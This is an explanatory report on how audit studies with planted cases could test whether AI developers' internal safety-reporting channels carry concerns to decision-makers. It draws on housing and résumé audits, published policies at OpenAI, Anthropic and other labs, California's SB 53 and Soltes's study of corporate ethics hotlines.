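# Testing AI developers' internal safety-reporting channels with planted cases

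## What an audit study is, and what it could ask of a reporting channel

In an audit study, researchers pose as ordinary users of an institution and record how it responds. Social scientists developed the method to measure racial discrimination by landlords and employers, and discrimination is still its main subject. It also suits other situations in which outsiders cannot easily check an institution's account of its own conduct.

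Companies that build advanced AI systems tell their staff that anyone can report a safety concern through internal channels and that serious concerns will reach senior leaders or the board. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether that happens. An audit study could test it with a planted case, which is an invented report, complaint or inquiry sent through a real channel to see what happens to it.

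In social science, an audit study is an experiment on people doing their normal work. It is usually blind, meaning that the people who handle the planted case do not know it is planted. The word "audit" can mislead because it has other meanings. When an accountant audits a company's books, the company knows. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) that computer scientists now use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

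### From estate agents to the post

In *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, Oh and Yinger (2015) cite a 1956 newspaper article as the earliest published reference to a housing audit they could find. The article describes tests that a New York civil rights committee ran in 1953 and 1954. A Black tester (the person who poses as an ordinary user) visited an estate agent's office and asked about apartments of a certain type. After that tester left, a white tester went in and made the same request. The committee tested 27 firms and found discrimination at 22.

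Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, gives two reasons for running an audit instead of asking the agents. People who discriminate have good reason to hide it from an interviewer, especially once the law forbids it, and some may not notice that they do it. Statistics on jobs or housing don't settle whether someone discriminated either, because they leave out things about an applicant that the employer or landlord could see. In the 1960s, a British team led by W. W. Daniel had the same doubts about interviews and decided to "put the matter to the test" with trios of applicants. By 1977 the US housing department was using the method nationally, with 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas.

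Oh and Yinger describe how a paired test works. Researchers choose testers who could pass for typical home-seekers and train them. They draw a random sample of advertised homes, and for each home they assign nearly the same income and household to two testers, one white and one from a minority. The testers contact the agent separately and visit if they get an appointment. Afterwards each writes down what happened, without consulting the other. The two visits form a matched pair of planted cases that are alike except for one detail, so researchers can attribute a difference in response to that detail.

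Sending visitors is expensive. A correspondence test sends a letter or an e-mail instead. Two British researchers, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, ran the first one in 1969, when they answered 128 job advertisements with 256 invented applications. They noted the need to control even for handwriting. Correspondence tests have since become the usual form of audit study, but they reveal less than visits do. As Oh and Yinger note, researchers who write to a housing agent learn about the agent's first response and little else.

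### The résumé experiment

One of the two most cited audit studies, according to Gaddis, is a correspondence test by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They objected to live testers because two people never differ in race alone, however carefully researchers match their height, dress and manner, and because testers who know the study's purpose may act, perhaps unintentionally, in ways that produce the result they expect. In a correspondence test, researchers can send the same résumé sometimes under one name and sometimes under another.

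In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and replaced the schools and employers with ones from the other city. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. They then counted the calls and e-mails inviting each applicant to an interview.

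| Name on the résumé | Weaker résumé | Stronger résumé | All résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| African-American-sounding | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |

Each row covers 2,435 résumés. Overall, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An applicant with a white-sounding name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while an applicant with an African-American-sounding name had to send about 15. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

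This experiment addresses two separate questions. The first is whether an application gets any response. For 83 percent of the advertisements, none of the invented applicants heard back. The second is whether the response depends on who sends the application or what it says. The name clearly mattered. A stronger résumé raised the response rate by about 2.3 percentage points for applicants with white-sounding names and by 0.5 points for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

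Discrimination researchers care mostly about the second question. An employer owes no applicant a call, so the 83 percent does not show wrongdoing. For a safety-reporting channel the first question matters more, because the developer has said that serious concerns will get through. If eight in ten planted cases disappeared, that would be bad news even if the channel lost reports at the same rate whoever sent them. The second question is still useful, because a contractor's report might get less far than a senior researcher's, or a report that mentions lawsuits might get further than one that describes the same danger in engineering terms.

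Audit studies that count callbacks don't measure who gets the job. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that they could not turn their result into a gap in hiring or pay. Vecchione and colleagues call this a "thin slice" view of a longer process. They cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring studies, only 13 of which looked at job offers, that found substantial further discrimination after the callback. In a reporting channel, the equivalent of a callback is the message thanking the sender for the report. A tester can easily collect that message but learns very little from it about whether anyone with authority read the concern. Finding that out usually requires access to information inside the company.

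### One concern, from an engineer to the board

Suppose an AI developer has told the public that a filter blocks its model's answers to dangerous questions about viruses. An engineer reading the logs notices that the filter has not run for one group of business customers for three weeks. The company will release a more capable model to the same customers in twelve days.

The engineer needs a reporting channel, which is any route the organisation offers for raising a concern, such as a manager, an e-mail address or an anonymous hotline. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a voluntary international standard, distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous reports. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the sender's name but protects it. If the engineer reports anonymously and the channel has no way to send messages back, nobody can ask them which customers the logs concern.

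If the engineer writes to the company's address for safety concerns, the first step is intake, when someone receives the report and records it. Even this step can fail, for example if the mailbox belongs to an employee who has left the company.

The next step is triage, where someone judges how serious the report is and who should handle it. ISO lists the likelihood and severity of harm among the things to consider. In this example, the judgement requires technical knowledge. A compliance officer who does not know what the filter is for could reasonably log the report as a software fault and send it to a maintenance team with a six-week queue. The new model would then be released with the filter off, even though nobody had ignored the engineer.

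If triage goes well, the next step is escalation, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority, in this case perhaps the head of safety and then the executive in charge of the release. The aim is to reach a decision-maker, a person or body able to change the outcome. Who that is depends on the change needed. An engineering director may be able to switch the filter back on, while delaying the release may take a safety committee or the board.

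ISO divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. Escalation is not a separate step, and a report could pass through all four without going above the person who triaged it. A concern can also lose its meaning on the way to the board. If the board's quarterly papers reduce the engineer's warning to a line such as "three product-quality reports, all under review", no director could act on it.

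For these reasons, the most useful single measure is the reach rate, which is the share of planted cases that reach a named decision-maker in recognisable form before a set deadline. In the example, a sensible deadline for reaching the board would be less than twelve days.

### Why policies and report counts are weak evidence

The easiest way to judge a channel is to read its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores AI companies on points such as whether everyone covered can easily find the policy and whether anonymous reporters can exchange messages with investigators. These scores are useful because a company whose policy offers no anonymous route is unlikely to run one in practice. But they don't show whether the channel works. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and found that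 a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a dead phone line, that reading the policy would not have revealed.

The other obvious evidence is the number of reports, but a low number fits very different situations. For example, staff at one developer might come across two serious problems in a year and report both. Staff at a second developer might come across 40. In half of these cases, the person who notices the problem knows that the channel exists, and in one in ten of those cases that person is willing to use it. The second developer then also receives two reports (40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2).

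The second company is made up, but some employees at real AI companies do seem to be uninformed about their reporting channels or afraid to use them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group, interviewed current and former staff of leading AI developers for *Call on AI Companies* (2025). One said they were "not well-informed" about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their policies, and a few quotations cannot show how common such views are. But the companies had offered little evidence to the contrary. According to *Call on AI Companies*, no major AI company was publishing data on how well its channel worked or what came of reports.

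Employees can fear retaliation even when no case of it has been proven. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her concerns were unrelated to the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues who remain draw their own conclusions. The paper calls for stronger legal protection, but this point holds even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues cannot verify that account either.

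Some evidence from outside the AI industry suggests that a reassuring formal record can hide worries. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026), by a team including Thilo Tamme and Andrej Levin, describes a consulting firm where employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 percent of sessions, depending on how high a score counts as favourable, the employee gave a favourable rating but later voiced a substantive concern. The study covered only 44 interviews at one firm, so the exact range should not carry much weight.

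AIWI counted sixteen cases in the year to February 2026 in which insiders took AI safety concerns to journalists anonymously. Some of those people may have tried an internal channel first, but any who did not would be missing from their employer's count of internal reports.

A high number of reports doesn't by itself show that a channel works, either. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo made numerous hotline reports about colleagues creating fraudulent customer accounts, but as Soltes recounts, the bank's officers did not follow them up.

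Planted cases avoid part of this problem. Researchers who send twenty reports know what each one described and when it entered the channel, so they can count the ones that never arrive. It is harder to say how much twenty cases can prove. Researchers also cannot measure employees' fear of reporting this way, because a tester posing as a worried employee has no career at stake. A channel could deliver every planted case to the board while real employees kept quiet. Surveys are better suited to measuring that fear, and in 2026 AIWI had one open to staff at six AI developers, with questions on the barriers to speaking up.

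## The routes a safety concern can take inside AI developers

Researchers can record where a planted case stops only if they know the route the company intended it to take. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their reporting procedures in enough detail to follow step by step. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not, so outsiders know their channels mainly from codes of conduct and survey answers.

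### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or that creates a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks a problem needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline opened in April 2024. Compliance manages the line and can send questions through it without learning who the reporter is.

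After intake, the process depends on which of the two labels the report gets. OpenAI has a timetable for misconduct reports and aims to acknowledge them within 2 business days. Someone then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. The reporter should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the allegations are serious, OpenAI may also notify its board's Audit Committee.

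For AI safety concerns, the policy sets no deadline at any stage. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts, and the matter can end there if they conclude that the right people have already made the decision in question or are making it. Otherwise Compliance may escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that advises OpenAI's leaders on the risks of new models) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Someone who reported anonymously will be told when the review is over.

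OpenAI adds that this review "is not considered a formal investigation". In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval. It is unclear whether those powers apply to safety concerns, because OpenAI does not formally investigate them.

The boundary between the two labels is also unclear. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's public rules for handling dangerous model capabilities, as an example of an AI safety concern. The engineer who finds that the virus filter has not run for three weeks may not know whether someone switched it off on purpose. Compliance might treat a report that a colleague disabled the filter as misconduct and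 answer it within two days, while a report that the filter isn't running could wait indefinitely, even though the danger is the same. Researchers could test this with two reports that are identical except that one says a colleague disabled the filter and the other says only that it isn't running.

A report that stops at Compliance may have been handled correctly. Companies knowingly accept some risks, and an employee who disagrees with a decision may be raising a problem that leaders have already considered. Planted cases rule out this explanation, because no executive can have considered an invented problem. If Compliance closes a planted case by saying that the right people are dealing with the problem, it has made a mistake, perhaps by confusing the case with a similar real one.

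Workers employed by outside firms may face an extra step. OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first if it isn't an emergency and doesn't involve OpenAI employees. The employer then decides whether to pass the report on, and OpenAI has no record of reports that the employer drops.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls this the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. By AIWI's count, OpenAI at least partly met 8 of 13 recommendations the group made on the previous version. AIWI credits OpenAI for the 2-day and 30-day targets but doesn't mention that they appear only in the misconduct procedure. It also points out that a reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to appeal or to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, and that OpenAI doesn't describe any monitoring of how well the system works.

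### Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of public rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a broader internal policy covers breaches of the law and of other company rules. The company also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. Staff could therefore raise the same concern through several channels, but outsiders can read the full procedure for only one.

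That procedure has fewer steps than OpenAI's. Formal reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the executive in charge of the RSP. The board receives quarterly updates. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the version Anthropic released in December 2025. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a hotline system, and reports about the officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president.

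A formal report gets to a senior person almost at once, but under the policy an informal conversation doesn't count as a report. According to Anthropic (2026), an update it issued to staff in February and posted publicly on 24 March also created a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches. This could encourage people who aren't sure of their facts to come forward, but some concerns could also get lost. If the engineer asks a colleague whether the broken filter violates the RSP and hears that someone will look into it, the engineer may believe the matter is on record. A test that sent only formal reports would miss this, so some testers should start with a question.

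Anthropic wrote the February update of its reporting policy to match version 3.0 of the RSP, which has changed four times since. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic's update log listed no newer version of the reporting policy as of 26 May. Researchers would need to base a planted case on the version of the RSP in force on the day they send it, or the officer could correctly reply that the report describes no breach.

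Anthropic's reporting policy also commits its compliance team to "periodic testing of the Hotline", and AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system. Testing could mean anything from calling the number once a year to check that someone answers to submitting an invented breach and following it to the board. Anthropic's update log, which ran to 26 May, contained no test results. AIWI says Anthropic informally shared some information during a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but that information concerned use of the system rather than tests of it.

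### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct, which also covers contractors, lists places to raise concerns and bans retaliation. In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind reported no changes since the previous year, so the Future of Life Institute relied on answers from the survey behind its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Based on those answers, Google earned full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and half marks for an appeal process. It earned 2 out of 10 for how easily the people covered can find the policy.

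Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only staff can read. By mid-2026 it was also drafting a separate procedure for AI risks. Under the draft, employees could report catastrophic dangers or breaches of Meta's AI safety framework, anonymously if they wished. All these reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta's description does not mention the board, and the Chief AI Officer may have a strong interest in releasing a model on time. A test at Meta should therefore measure separately how many planted cases reach those executives and how many reach a board member.

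Meta's treatment of a former employee may also affect who uses the channel. An arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces fines of $50,000 per breach. The Future of Life Institute argues that enforcing her non-disparagement agreement undermines Meta's reasonable written policy.

Outsiders know very little about xAI's reporting routes. The company said in the 2025 survey that it had a non-public policy, and it did not return the 2026 survey. It has stated publicly that employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. This is an external route, and it is unclear from the statement where an internal report would go.

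Researchers could not calculate a reach rate for any of these three companies from public information. They would first need each company to tell them who is supposed to receive a serious concern, and by when.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature set some minimum standards in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The duties on reporting channels apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has used over 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Such a company must do the following:

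- offer a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports
- send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and on any action taken
- share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing

These duties cover only some employees and some concerns. The process is for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. The employee must believe that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving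 expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The engineer's filter could meet this test, since it blocks dangerous answers about viruses. It is less clear whether the engineer does. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary by Abra Ganz and AIWI's Karl Koch, notes that a court could read the definition broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only a few members of a safety team. AIWI thinks OpenAI may be treating all its employees as covered, because OpenAI's policy does not restrict who can use the anonymous line. Contractors are not covered. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists their removal from the whistleblower protections among the changes to the bill.

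Ganz and Koch see the quarterly board updates as a check on the channel. They are probably the most useful part of SB 53 for a test, because they give the company a legal reason to have a path from the hotline to the directors. The check depends on triage, though, because directors may never receive a report that a compliance officer has misfiled as a software fault. It could also come too late, because the new model comes out in twelve days and a company could meet both the monthly and the quarterly deadline after the release.

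The law also refers to sharing "the disclosures and responses", which seems to mean more than a count or a one-line summary. AIWI found no explicit promise in OpenAI's policy of either the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide both in practice, and a planted case is one way to check.

SB 53 does not require companies to test their channels, and it will not produce public figures on them. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports, but only of those that reach the Attorney General's office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, fines for breaking the state's whistleblower rules are capped at $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million.

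Companies listed on a US stock exchange have a further duty under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board's audit committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and for letting employees raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long had to follow these rules. Anthropic now has to as well, because it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The rules do not cover AI safety, so the engineer's report would qualify only if the broken filter also raised a question about the company's accounts. Still, a listed developer must already have a way for an anonymous employee to reach a committee of directors. Researchers could plant both an accounting complaint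 and a safety concern and compare how far each gets.

The clearest official support for testing comes from the US Justice Department. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions that prosecutors use when deciding how to treat a company suspected of a crime. Prosecutors ask whether the company checks that employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it periodically tests the hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a January 2026 review by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says the current US administration has kept policies that encourage effective internal reporting systems.

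This guidance creates no legal duty, and a company could follow it by tracking a real report instead of planting one. But a company can track only the reports it has recorded, so this method would miss any calls the hotline lost.

### How the outside ratings compare

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features in five groups. It used published documents and survey answers, and gave 0 where it had no information.

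| Company | Channels and access | Protection of reporters | Investigation | Governance and quality checks | AI-specific provisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

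The order of the top three shouldn't carry much weight, because only 0.3 points separate first from third and correcting any of the following OpenAI scores could change it. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a hotline that allows it. It got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its policy makes those commitments only for misconduct. It also got full marks for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders in the same policy.

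AIWI also rates companies on the openness of their reporting systems, not the quality. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, Level 1 means that a company has published its policy, and Level 2 means that it has published evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how satisfied reporters were. OpenAI has reached Level 1. The published table still shows Anthropic below Level 1 because AIWI compiled it before Anthropic released its partial policy. No AI company has reached Level 2. Such disclosure is more common in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

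Agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIWI contributed research to the whistleblowing section of the 2025 index. There is little room for a scoring error, however, in the finding that all nine companies got 0 both for regularly measuring how well their reporting system works and for having an outside body audit it. Some may measure privately. Anthropic, for instance, scored 0 despite its commitment to monitoring.

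Neither organisation's ratings mention a planted-case test at any AI developer. A company could have run one without publishing the results, and Anthropic's compliance team may have done so under its promise to test the hotline. But employees have no published test to help them decide whether to trust a channel.

### Who can see each stage

A tester who sends a planted case from outside the compliance team sees only the first and last stages of its handling. The table, modeled on the procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic, lists what a test would record at each stage.

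| Stage | What researchers would record | What the tester can see | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Whether the company treats the message as a report or as an informal question | The reply, if there is one | The manager or colleague who received it |
| Intake | When the report entered the system, and whether its text is complete | An acknowledgement or a case number | Hotline provider and compliance staff |
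| Triage | Which label the report got, and who took charge of it | Follow-up questions, which may hint at the label | Compliance staff |
| Expert review | Who assessed the danger, and what they concluded | Technical questions, if the experts have any | Compliance staff and the experts |
| Escalation | When someone passed the concern up, to whom and in what words | Nothing | The sender and the recipient |
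| Arrival at a decision-maker | Whether an executive or director received the concern in recognisable form before the deadline | Nothing | The decision-maker and whoever prepares the board's papers |
| Feedback | What the company told the reporter, and when | The whole message | Compliance staff |

The public sees none of this. Without the company's help, researchers could measure how quickly it acknowledges reports and whether it sends monthly updates. To calculate a reach rate, they would need the case file and the board's papers, or a director willing to tell them which concerns reached the board. The final message to the reporter is a poor substitute for this evidence, since it could look the same whether the board had discussed the concern or a compliance officer had closed it alone.

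Real cases rarely show the missing stages, because outsiders usually hear about a concern only after it has left the company. There is an unusually detailed public record of one escalation at Alibaba, whose cloud division develops the Qwen models, but it concerned an alleged sexual assault and was unrelated to AI.

The Future of Life Institute recounts that an Alibaba employee complained internally about her manager and a client, and the company did not act. In August 2021 she posted the accusation publicly, and it spread across Alibaba's internal network and Chinese social media. The chief executive then called the episode "shameful", and Alibaba dismissed the manager. In November it dismissed the employee too, accusing her of spreading false information. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case inside the company.

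Her complaint reached the top, but by a route that is not in any policy and that led to eleven people losing their jobs. It is still unclear where the internal complaint had stopped. A vice-president who resigned over the affair sued her for defamation that December and denied ignoring the complaint.

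## Test inquiries to the ethics hotlines of 250 US companies

In the summer and autumn of 2017, Soltes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, sent invented inquiries to the ethics hotlines of large American companies and recorded the responses. Like any tester outside the compliance team, he could see the companies' replies but not their case files or board papers. No other study comes as close to testing an AI developer's reporting channel. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) gives the full text of the inquiries and the detailed results. The journal version, published two years later, reports the same share of companies with obstacles to reporting, with slightly more cautious wording on how many replied.

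### Choosing the companies and writing the inquiries

Soltes began with 3,643 listed US companies, kept the 685 in the S&P 500 or the S&P 400 index of mid-sized firms, and drew 250 of those at random. He excluded smaller companies because they might have found it odd to receive several inquiries in two months and were less likely to offer a web form or an e-mail address. He expected this restriction to make hotlines look better than they are on average, because larger companies are more likely to have a dedicated compliance department.

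He wrote four inquiries, each about a different kind of misconduct:

- bribery: a city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school, and the council makes zoning decisions that affect the company
- financial manipulation: a supervisor suggests holding back some invoices because last quarter's late bills have eaten into this quarter's budget
- harassment: a colleague appears in a photograph of a white-supremacist rally, holding a sign with a swastika
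- discrimination: an employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons expects to lose client work to colleagues who do

Asking about four subjects protected the study from bad luck, such as an inquiry arriving in a week when the compliance team was busy. It also made the inquiries less conspicuous. According to the hotline provider NAVEX, less than 2% of hotline reports concerned accounting, auditing or financial reporting, so a run of accounting questions would have stood out.

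To make the texts realistic, Soltes read trade magazines, news stories and NAVEX's annual figures, then showed a set of drafts to several experienced compliance officers, none of whom worked for a company in the sample. He told them only that he was studying hotlines, and he approached people he already knew so that word would not spread through the profession. The officers found his first drafts too precise and neatly formatted. He rewrote them in the looser style of a real employee's message and kept the four that the officers agreed were plausible.

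The drawback of the looser style was that two companies could read the same message differently. Researchers planting a case at an AI developer would face the same trade-off. They would also need engineers among their reviewers, because a compliance officer might not notice a technical error in a message about a broken virus filter.

### Why the messages were questions

Companies rarely tell the person who made an allegation what they did about it, and several told Soltes that they would not share disciplinary decisions. An outside researcher who reports misconduct may therefore have nothing to measure. Soltes instead asked for advice about something that had not happened yet or was still going on, such as whether to follow a supervisor's suggestion about invoices. A company that takes its hotline seriously has a reason to answer such a message.

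The wording also limited the harm the study could do, which mattered to the university's lawyers. The inquiries named nobody and gave few details, so a company could not easily start an expensive investigation without first asking for more. If a web form required the sender to choose a relationship to the company, Soltes left the default, "employee", but added that he wanted to remain anonymous and not give his position.

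But answering a question is easier than investigating an allegation. A company that gives advice quickly but neglects reports of misconduct would still get a high rating for its hotline in this study. Using the same method at an AI developer could also fail to test its formal reporting procedure. At Anthropic, for example, a planted case phrased as a question might count as an informal inquiry and never enter that procedure.

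Soltes had also planned to use telephone hotlines, but in pilot calls the message a company would have received depended heavily on how well the call-taker wrote it down. Correcting the text during the call could have taken more than 30 minutes per inquiry. Two calls to one company went dead, after 11 and 13 minutes, each time while the representative was looking for a PIN that would allow follow-up. He could not tell whether this was a coincidence or an attempt to get rid of him.

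He therefore sent every inquiry through a web form, or by e-mail if there was no form. This gave all the companies the same text, but it left out the risk that a call-centre worker could distort a real caller's report, such as an engineer's technical warning, before it reaches the company. A test at a developer with a telephone line should include some calls and compare what the worker wrote with the tester's script.

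The inquiries went out in random order over two months, spaced so that no company received two within a few days. About two weeks after each one, Soltes checked for a response, ignoring automatic thank-you messages. He counted an inquiry as closed if the company shut the case without answering or sent nothing within fourteen days. If a company asked for more information, he did not provide it.

### Hotlines that did not work

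Soltes also checked whether each web and telephone hotline worked. When he called a telephone hotline, he said he wanted to make an anonymous report. Once the person confirmed that this was possible, he said he would call back later. He could not test 19 companies, some of which put their hotline details behind a staff login. He found at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 companies, which is 20% of all 250 and 21% of the 231 he could test.

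| Obstacle | Number found |
|---|---|
| Link leads only to the hotline provider's general website | 20 |
| Web form cannot be filled in accurately, for example because the company's locations are missing | 13 |
| Web page does not load | 6 |
| E-mail bounces | 4 |
| Telephone line is disconnected | 2 |
| Other | 8 |

Some less common obstacles were more worrying than a dead link. At one company, an employee answered the number printed in the code of conduct but told the caller it was the wrong one, because she did not think recording such reports was her job. She later realised her mistake, used caller ID to ring back and offered to take an anonymous report, even though she now had the caller's number. Another company's anonymous e-mail address rejected any message that did not come from a company account, so employees could use it only by revealing who they were.

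An obstacle on one route does not close the others, so the 20% figure is not the share of companies where nobody could report anything. Only four companies had more than one obstacle. Someone who followed a link to the provider's general website and then called the provider would learn that they had to ask their employer for the right address. Asking is awkward for a person who wants to stay anonymous, but they might still manage to report.

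Soltes separately identifies obstacles serious enough to count as a broken channel, such as bounced e-mails and disconnected lines. By his counts there were 16, affecting at most 7% of the companies he could test. Adding the 13 web forms that a reporter could not fill in accurately would raise that maximum to 13%.

These figures could be too high or too low. Some companies may have given staff newer contact details on an internal website and left an old document online. An outside tester also misses faults that only the company can see. One company, whose hotline had looked fine from outside, answered the bribery inquiry three weeks after receiving it, a week past the cut-off, and explained that "something happened with the mailbox".

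Outside providers ran more than 90% of the telephone hotlines and all but one of the 154 web hotlines. Two providers, NAVEX and Convercent, ran 91% of the web hotlines. Many of the faults were therefore mismatches between the company's documents and the provider's system, for instance when a code of conduct gave the wrong link. Soltes suggests that hotlines may work well when they are new and then decay because nobody maintains them. An AI developer could catch most such faults without a planted case by having someone follow its published links and call its number every month.

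Soltes also read what each company's code of conduct said about anonymity. Thirty-three of the 250, or 13%, discouraged anonymous reports, typically by urging reporters to identify themselves or warning that an anonymous report might be impossible to investigate. Companies with more violations of the law in the previous three years were more likely to discourage anonymity, with the estimated likelihood rising from 10% for a company with one violation to 17% for a company with three. There can also be an innocent reason for discouraging anonymity, since investigators find it harder to follow up a report from someone they cannot identify.

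They also scored worse on a measure that uses features such as a company's age, losses and growth to predict weaknesses in its financial controls. Oddly, companies that scored worse on this measure were less likely to have a broken hotline. Soltes tentatively suggests that companies with strong controls get fewer hotline reports and so don't notice the faults. An outsider could not have found the broken hotlines by looking for badly run companies. Similarly, an AI developer's good general reputation would be weak evidence that its reporting channel works.

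### What the companies replied

Soltes's results cover 638 inquiries. Four to each of the 250 companies would have made 1,000, but he sent none to companies that could take reports only by telephone.

| Inquiry | Number sent | Closed or unanswered after two weeks | Average days to first reply | Average length of reply, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | 152 | 15 (9.9%) | 5.1 | 116 |
| Financial manipulation | 161 | 12 (7.5%) | 4.1 | 175 |
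| Harassment | 164 | 19 (11.6%) | 4.2 | 135 |
| Discrimination | 161 | 18 (11.2%) | 5.3 | 145 |
| All | 638 | 64 (10.0%) | 4.7 | 143 |

The averages seem to include some late replies, because they cover more inquiries than the companies answered in time.

The draft says that more than 90% of firms responded in a timely manner, but the table counts inquiries rather than firms, and 574 answers out of 638 is just under 90%. Soltes's journal version says that approximately 10% of firms did not respond in time. Either way, the result counts against the view that companies set up hotlines for legal protection and then ignore them. The differences in closure between the four subjects were small enough to be due to chance, so companies do not seem to have reserved their attention for the accounting complaints that the law requires them to accept.

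Most companies asked for more details before answering, and Soltes counted that as a response. For the bribery inquiry, 46 companies gave a direct answer without asking any questions, and 52% of those said lending the parking lot was acceptable. ProMarket, a website on competition and business, reported this as 52% of all the companies that received the inquiry. The true share is about 16%, or roughly 24 of 152 companies.

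Those companies were not necessarily wrong. Experienced compliance staff read the same few sentences and reached opposite conclusions. One of those companies explained at length that a rezoning request would go through the city's planning department and a planning commission, that no single council member could decide it, and that this member could abstain if it came to a vote. Others refused outright, citing their rules on bribery and lobbying.

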